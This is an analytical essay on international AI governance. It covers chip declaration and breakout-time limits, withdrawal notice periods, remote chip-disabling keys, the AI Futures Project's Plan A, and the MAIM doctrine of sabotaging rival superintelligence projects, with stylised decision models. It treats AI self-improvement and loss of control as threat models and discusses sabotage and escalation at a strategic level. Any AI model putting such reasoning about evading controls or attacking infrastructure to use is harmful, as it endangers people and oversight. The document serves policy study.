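The first few months would be particularly risky because members would have 120 days to find and declare their chips, and a government with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden model within that time. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which sites with more than 100,000 chips must be declared within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30. They worry that declaring in stages would give states more chances to hide chips. But the largest sites are the hardest to hide and could be misused fastest, so there is a good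 case for declaring them first.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

Under a proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, governments would decide how long a breakout should take. They would then permit only models from which a skilled and well-funded team would need at least that long to reach dangerous capabilities, such as self-improvement without human help or the ability to enable biological attacks.

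The target is two to three years. Any estimate is likely to be very uncertain, so the proposal seeks confidence that the true figure is at least one year, which would give slow institutions time to react. The authorities could also tighten the limits. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, they might order developers to delete their most capable models. If someone published a forbidden model, the authorities might reduce the number of chips each organisation could hold. The proposal would begin with the deletion of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models.

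The proposal's figures suggest that deletion might not be enough. The author thinks that AI is one to two years from fully automating its own development and that the best published models are six to eight months behind the best private ones. Deleting every model better than the published ones would therefore restore a lead time of only 18 to 32 months at the current pace. Governments would probably have to remove chips as well.

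Even that range may be too high. The researchers who built a deleted model would still know how they did it, and with a working data centre they might rebuild it in about three months.

The proposal takes the 2015 Iran agreement as its precedent. Breakout time would depend on the limits on both models and chips, as it did on the limits on Iran's uranium stock and centrifuges. A pause that permits a more capable model could keep the same breakout time by allowing fewer chips.

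Negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal could calculate breakout time from quantities that inspectors could check, but nobody knows how much work separates a permitted AI model from a dangerous one, or how much the permitted models would speed up that work. Inspectors also could not prove that a developer had deleted every copy of a model.

The author blames politics for the Iran agreement's collapse and thinks the method was sound. That is partly right, but the politics of an AI agreement would be harder in one respect. The 2015 agreement limited one country, which had no nuclear weapons, and stronger countries policed it. The United States and China would have to police each other, and each would have a reason to dispute an estimate that required it to delete its best model.

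Officials could estimate breakout time from how long similar past advances took. They could also give a team in a secure facility a few months to improve a permitted model and measure its progress. Either approach would require a large extrapolation, and the second could produce the dangerous methods the agreement is meant to prevent. A target of two to three years would therefore be hard to enforce directly, but it is a good reason to set strict limits on chips and training.

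Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could tighten limits immediately by lowering a threshold if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could restore the looser limit.

### Expiry and relaxation

An agreement also needs rules for how its limits end. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for allowing larger training runs. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

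Finke found that none of the comparable treaties he examined specified an achievement that would end it. The conditions he considers for ending an AI agreement include a consensus among safety experts, progress in explaining how models produce their outputs, and an absence of serious incidents. Some would be easy to manipulate. A company that wanted the limits lifted could work towards passing a test without making its models safer, while someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident.

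A fixed expiry date also lets developers who expect the agreement to lapse spend its last years preparing for a race. Five years is a long time for an agreement to hold if members keep adding chips, since cooperation in Gan's main example fails after less than 19 months. A limit on chip production would make Finke's timetable more plausible.

### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke would let members leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He considers a case in which a country outside the agreement has fallen well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. He wants members to be able to resume development in time to stay ahead, so he sets the notice period no longer than the time it took to build the fastest data centre, which was about four months.

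On this reasoning, the notice period mainly delays the member that leaves. The next table uses the earlier estimates, under which a developer with a working data centre needs three months to train and finish a model. It assumes that the departing member has such a data centre but cannot start training until its notice period ends.

| What the outsider has when it starts | Outsider finishes (month) | Member finishes if it gives notice at once (month) | Member finishes if it takes two months to notice (month) |
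|---|---|---|---|
| Money and a willing chip supplier | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| Chips and a suitable building | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| A working data centre | 3 | 7 | 9 |

In Finke's case, the member at best ties with the outsider, and only if it discovers the construction on the first day. If the outsider can convert a data centre already in use for something else, the outsider finishes four months before the member. Even with no notice period, the member could at best tie, because both would then need three months. Finke says his figure assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent growth in outsiders' computing power. Controls on outsiders' chips would help more than a different notice period.

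A notice period between the United States and China has to protect the country that stays in the agreement. If China announced its withdrawal, the United States could give notice the same day, and both could resume training four months later. But if China started training on the day of its announcement, it would finish a month before its notice expired. Four months' notice is therefore enough only if inspectors remain at the data centres throughout and can confirm that no forbidden training has begun.

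Some treaties have stricter withdrawal rules. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice before leaving. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires 12 months, and a member involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. But a long notice period keeps honest members waiting while an outsider catches up. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

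### Holding the keys to a rival's chips

Some researchers propose letting countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. As Finke describes it, any member could halt another's AI development by withholding its key. A response could then take days instead of the months sanctions might need.

How quickly withholding new keys would stop the chips depends on how long each key lasts. If chips needed a new key every week, a government that found a breach just after issuing one would have to wait seven days for the chips to stop. In that time, 100,000 H100s could complete about a quarter of a run of 10²⁶ operations, while a site with 1.1 million could finish the whole run in under three days. Keys at the largest sites would have to expire at least daily.

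The locks would also have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks good enough to resist a capable state that feared being caught would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might be ready within months. They think fitting locks to existing chips could take one to two years, provided governments already know where the chips are.

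One draft agreement lets its governing council disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus, so either could block an order against itself. Other members could still respond separately, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disrupting the violator's programme. If each country held a key to disable the other's chips, neither would need the other's consent, but either could also halt the other's economy over an unrelated dispute.

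A fast switch therefore also needs agreed rules for using it. Governments would need to settle what evidence justifies a halt, who examines it and how to turn the chips back on. The 2015 Iran agreement set deadlines for inspections and for restoring sanctions, and an AI agreement would need similar rules with much shorter deadlines.

### Plan A

The most ambitious use of mutual control is in Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. The project wants the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, and thinks it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power over AI across more companies and countries.

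In the agreement that the blogger hardlyworking1 proposes in *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure. They then stop all new training, probably by verifying that chips only run existing models, and begin a long negotiation. Training resumes when they have agreed on a system in which leading companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The pause can't safely continue forever, because a longer one gives a secret violator more time to finish.

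Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. About 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

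If the agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added under it. Each would hold switches that could disable the other's new chips. They might also build data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

Plan A addresses the danger of growing compute through the destruction of compute added since the agreement began. If the stock had grown 100-fold, destroying the additions would make a given training run take 100 times as long. Published algorithms and existing weights would survive, so developers would not return to where they were when the agreement began.

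Plan A and Scher and colleagues' draft also differ over how much secret computing power to tolerate. Plan A expects the public projects to stay ahead of any secret one. In its scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The secret project would have only 0.5 per cent as much research computing power as everyone else, but by the earlier formula it could complete 10²⁶ operations in under six days.

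That may be acceptable if the danger comes from falling behind, but not if a single forbidden model could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues take the second view and argue that the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total.

The two proposals also disagree about research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted to restrict publication, arguing that open research could produce an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A member of the project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them with enough political support. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese researchers watched each other in secret, both governments would learn of any breakthrough and could use it covertly.

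Publication tends to make lead times more equal but shorter. This trade is reasonable if inspectors can find nearly all the chips, but bad if a few thousand hidden chips would be enough.

### Costs, outsiders and enforcement

All these proposals would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and exempt activities that officials judge safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exemptions would preserve much of AI's current value, but nobody knows how much value would be lost by delaying better AI.

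The leading country would also give up some of its advantage. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would cost the United States its lead, but argue that a race would be worse. A government will accept that argument only if it shares their view of the danger. A leading country that considers the risk small would want better terms than its rival, and the rival might then see less reason to join.

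Countries outside the agreement could undo it if they obtained enough chips. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or the machines that make them, but could buy chips themselves for monitored use. This would give outsiders a reason to join and lengthen the lead time of those that don't. Transfers of chip-making machines would need the council's approval even between members, because a country could join, build chip factories and then leave.

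Open withdrawal by a major power is harder to prevent. Scher and colleagues concede that methods for catching secret violations do not stop open ones. Plan A calls for destroying chips in response to withdrawal, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Destroying data centres would immediately harm citizens and companies on both sides. It also would not help China win the race, because the United States is ahead and could copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. The threat is credible only while both governments fear uncontrolled AI more than those losses, which could change under a new president.

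*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how countries would see and destroy one another's computing power but has almost no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because a government that must choose between ignoring a small violation and triggering the destruction of both countries' new chips will probably ignore the violation. Temporary halts at single sites would be easier to use and therefore more credible.

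No government appears to have adopted any of these terms. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop developing AI. Finke wrote in 2026 that efforts to reach an international agreement were still at a very early stage. He notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that year they favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which need less political support. These measures could shorten the detection delay but would not change each country's lead time.

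## Sabotage threats and crisis stability between AI powers

If a government believes that a rival's AI project will soon give the rival a decisive advantage, and no agreement can stop the project in time, the government has few good choices. It can race, try to steal the rival's model, accept promises that the rival could later break, or try to disable the project.

AI may never give any country a decisive advantage over its rivals. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that even a very capable system would struggle to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and that dozens of warheads might survive for use in retaliation. But a government that fears defeat may attack even if its fear is unjustified.

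### The proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence rather than wait for it to succeed. The rival could use a superintelligence to dominate every other country, or lose control of it and possibly endanger everyone. Each power should therefore expect its rivals to disable any such project before completion, which should deter it from trying. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

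The main activity that "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

A state would begin with espionage and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres or power plants. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

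*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI powers but could break down if it is not carefully maintained. It recommends that governments tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. It also recommends an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers open to retaliation. The standoff is meant to last only until governments have better means of verification.

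Unlike mutual assured destruction, which works by retaliation, MAIM is a threat of preventive attack, so the attacker has to judge how close its rival is to success.

### What could make the threat fail

The threat of sabotage depends on at least five conditions, and each becomes harder to meet if progress is fast, developers have copied the weights, or the project has moved to protected or scattered sites.

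| Condition | If progress is fast | If copies of the weights exist | If sites are protected or scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observable threshold | The project may cross it unnoticed | Work may continue where nobody is looking | Outsiders see less of the work |
| Enough warning | Weeks may remain instead of months | A new site can skip the main training run | Detection takes longer |
| A project that attackers can disable | It may finish before they are ready | Destroying one site leaves the model intact | They must reach more sites, or better-defended ones |
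| A delay that outlasts recovery | Even a brief lead may be decisive | Developers restart from a copy | Other sites carry on |
| Controlled escalation | Leaders may skip the milder steps | Attackers may widen their list of targets | Only the more violent options may work |

The threshold has attracted the most criticism. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that a recursion is about the last point when anyone could react, and might move too fast for rivals to identify and stop. A recursion also has no clear beginning, because AI systems can take over research gradually, in steps too small to justify an attack.

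Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that intelligence agencies may also watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors. Conversely, a government that saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service could mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Espionage could help, but the target cannot easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor its project or copy it.

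Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

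The comparison is weaker than it looks because a nationwide blackout would be obvious, and the United States could decide how to respond afterwards. A government trying to prevent superintelligence has to act before the technology exists, on evidence that may be ambiguous. A vague threat may make a rival more cautious, but the government that made it still has to decide when to carry it out.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, which could support earlier and clearer thresholds. Abecassis considers this circular, since the threat depends on information that only inspections would provide. Espionage may provide enough information at first, because security at most AI companies is poor. But as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda for MIRI, relying on espionage requires security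 that is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival government.

### Disabling a project for long enough

Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting a large data centre is impractical. Building one underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. If an ordinary one takes 18 months, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years, during which a rival could object or interfere.

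Spreading the work across existing sites would be quicker. Michael Mazarr, who edited the 1997 book on virtual nuclear arsenals and now works at RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). This is a good objection to threats against a whole industry, but a weaker one to covert interference with one project.

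The effects of covert interference may not last, however, because developers can return to an earlier copy of a model and resume training. If each attack sets a project back two months and the attacker needs three months to prepare the next one, the project still gains a month of progress every three months, so a year's work takes about three years. If better defences reduce the setback to one month, the same work takes 18 months. Abecassis reports that sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped them in the war games he has seen, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

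Copying weights can also favour peace. Delaney observes that if China can steal American models, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, and China then has no need to attack. But China has fewer chips to run the stolen models.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a different difficulty in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives up its project in response to the threat loses roughly what it would lose in an attack. Suppose success is worth 100, an attempt costs 5, and a state that doesn't try gets nothing. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of escaping sabotage is above 5 per cent, so even sabotage that works nine times out of ten would not deter the state. Iklé saw the same weakness in responses that only restore the previous balance. Adding punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, would deter more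 strongly but make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing inspections. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to slow a project, but that is a weaker claim than saying states would not attempt such a project.

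Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. The estimates are personal judgements, and lowering or raising all three by ten percentage points changes the result to 15 or 39 per cent.

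### Less time to act and more pressure to act early

A short lead time gives a government considering an attack less opportunity to stop the project, but also makes waiting for better evidence more dangerous.

Suppose a rival's success would cost the government 100, and any attack, justified or not, would cost it 20. The government thinks there is a probability q that the rival is close to success. If the danger is real, an attack now has a probability n of working. If the government waits for conclusive evidence, the probability that it can still attack successfully is w, and if the evidence comes too late it does not attack. Its average losses are

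attack now: 20 + 100q(1 − n)

wait: q × [20w + 100(1 − w)].

Attacking now is better when

q > 1 ÷ (5n − 4w).

The probabilities in the table are invented to show how the answer changes as time runs out.

| Time left | Chance that an attack now works (n) | Chance that a later attack works (w) | How sure the government must be to attack now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 100% | 90% | 71% |
| Months | 90% | 50% | 40% |
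| Weeks | 80% | 10% | 28% |
| Days | 10% | 0% | Never worthwhile |

With weeks left, the government would attack even on evidence that is probably wrong, but with days left it would not attack even if it were certain, because the attack would almost always fail. A government that foresees the situation in the last row has a reason to act before reaching it. More frequent inspections or a slower project would raise w and make waiting safer.

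Arnold describes a spiral in which each of two AI powers expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than their proposal, MAIM. They argue that states would have these fears without MAIM, and that agreed rules might make states less likely to misread each other. This is partly right, but a declared policy of sabotage would also encourage governments to prepare attacks and to mistake ordinary accidents for hostile acts.

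Proponents of MAIM compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not reassuring, because the 2025 strikes ended inspections at the bombed sites and another war followed within a year. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

### Resilience or an agreed halt

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, keep up with the other's progress, and prepare its society for cyberattacks and other harm from AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win or slow the race.

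These proposals call for the protection that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country lasting dominance. If he is right, protecting data centres removes a temptation to attack. If progress is sudden, protection could end a rival's last chance to intervene, which would give it a reason to attack during construction, as Israel attacked Iraq's reactor before it started up.

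Barnett and Scher compare a sabotage regime with an internationally agreed halt and two other possible futures. Their ratings of the risks are:

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| American government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
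| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

They favour a halt, and the ratings are their own judgements. They think the advantages of a sabotage regime are that it would slow AI development and need little cooperation. But countries that no longer feared each other might still build dangerous AI for economic reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a halt without verification or the threat of force would be "toothless".

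A sabotage regime and an agreed halt have much in common. Barnett and Scher say a sabotage regime works only if states can detect and respond to dangerous development within the breakout time. States could lengthen that time by dismantling data centres and chip factories or returning to weaker models, which would resemble an agreed halt. An agreed halt may also require force. Abecassis recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

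Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the slow, visible work of building advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Governments would then face less pressure to act on weak evidence, but this would delay some of AI's benefits.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about incidents. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. China confirmed both measures the next day but called the talks an AI dialogue.

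*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes US and Chinese government statements about a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for "incidents". Officials could use the dialogue to discuss dangerous AI development. Neither quoted passage defines "incidents" or commits the governments to give notice of a large training run or a move to fully automated research.

On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each country alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where they planned to meet during a summit on 18 and 19 November.

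The communication channel could still help prevent a war. If a data centre failed without explanation, its owner could, before retaliating, ask the other government whether it was responsible. But that government might lie, and the channel offers no way to check its answer.

Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would come closer to providing warning of dangerous development, because officials who use similar tests may recognise the same dangers. But testing a finished model would come too late to stop its training.
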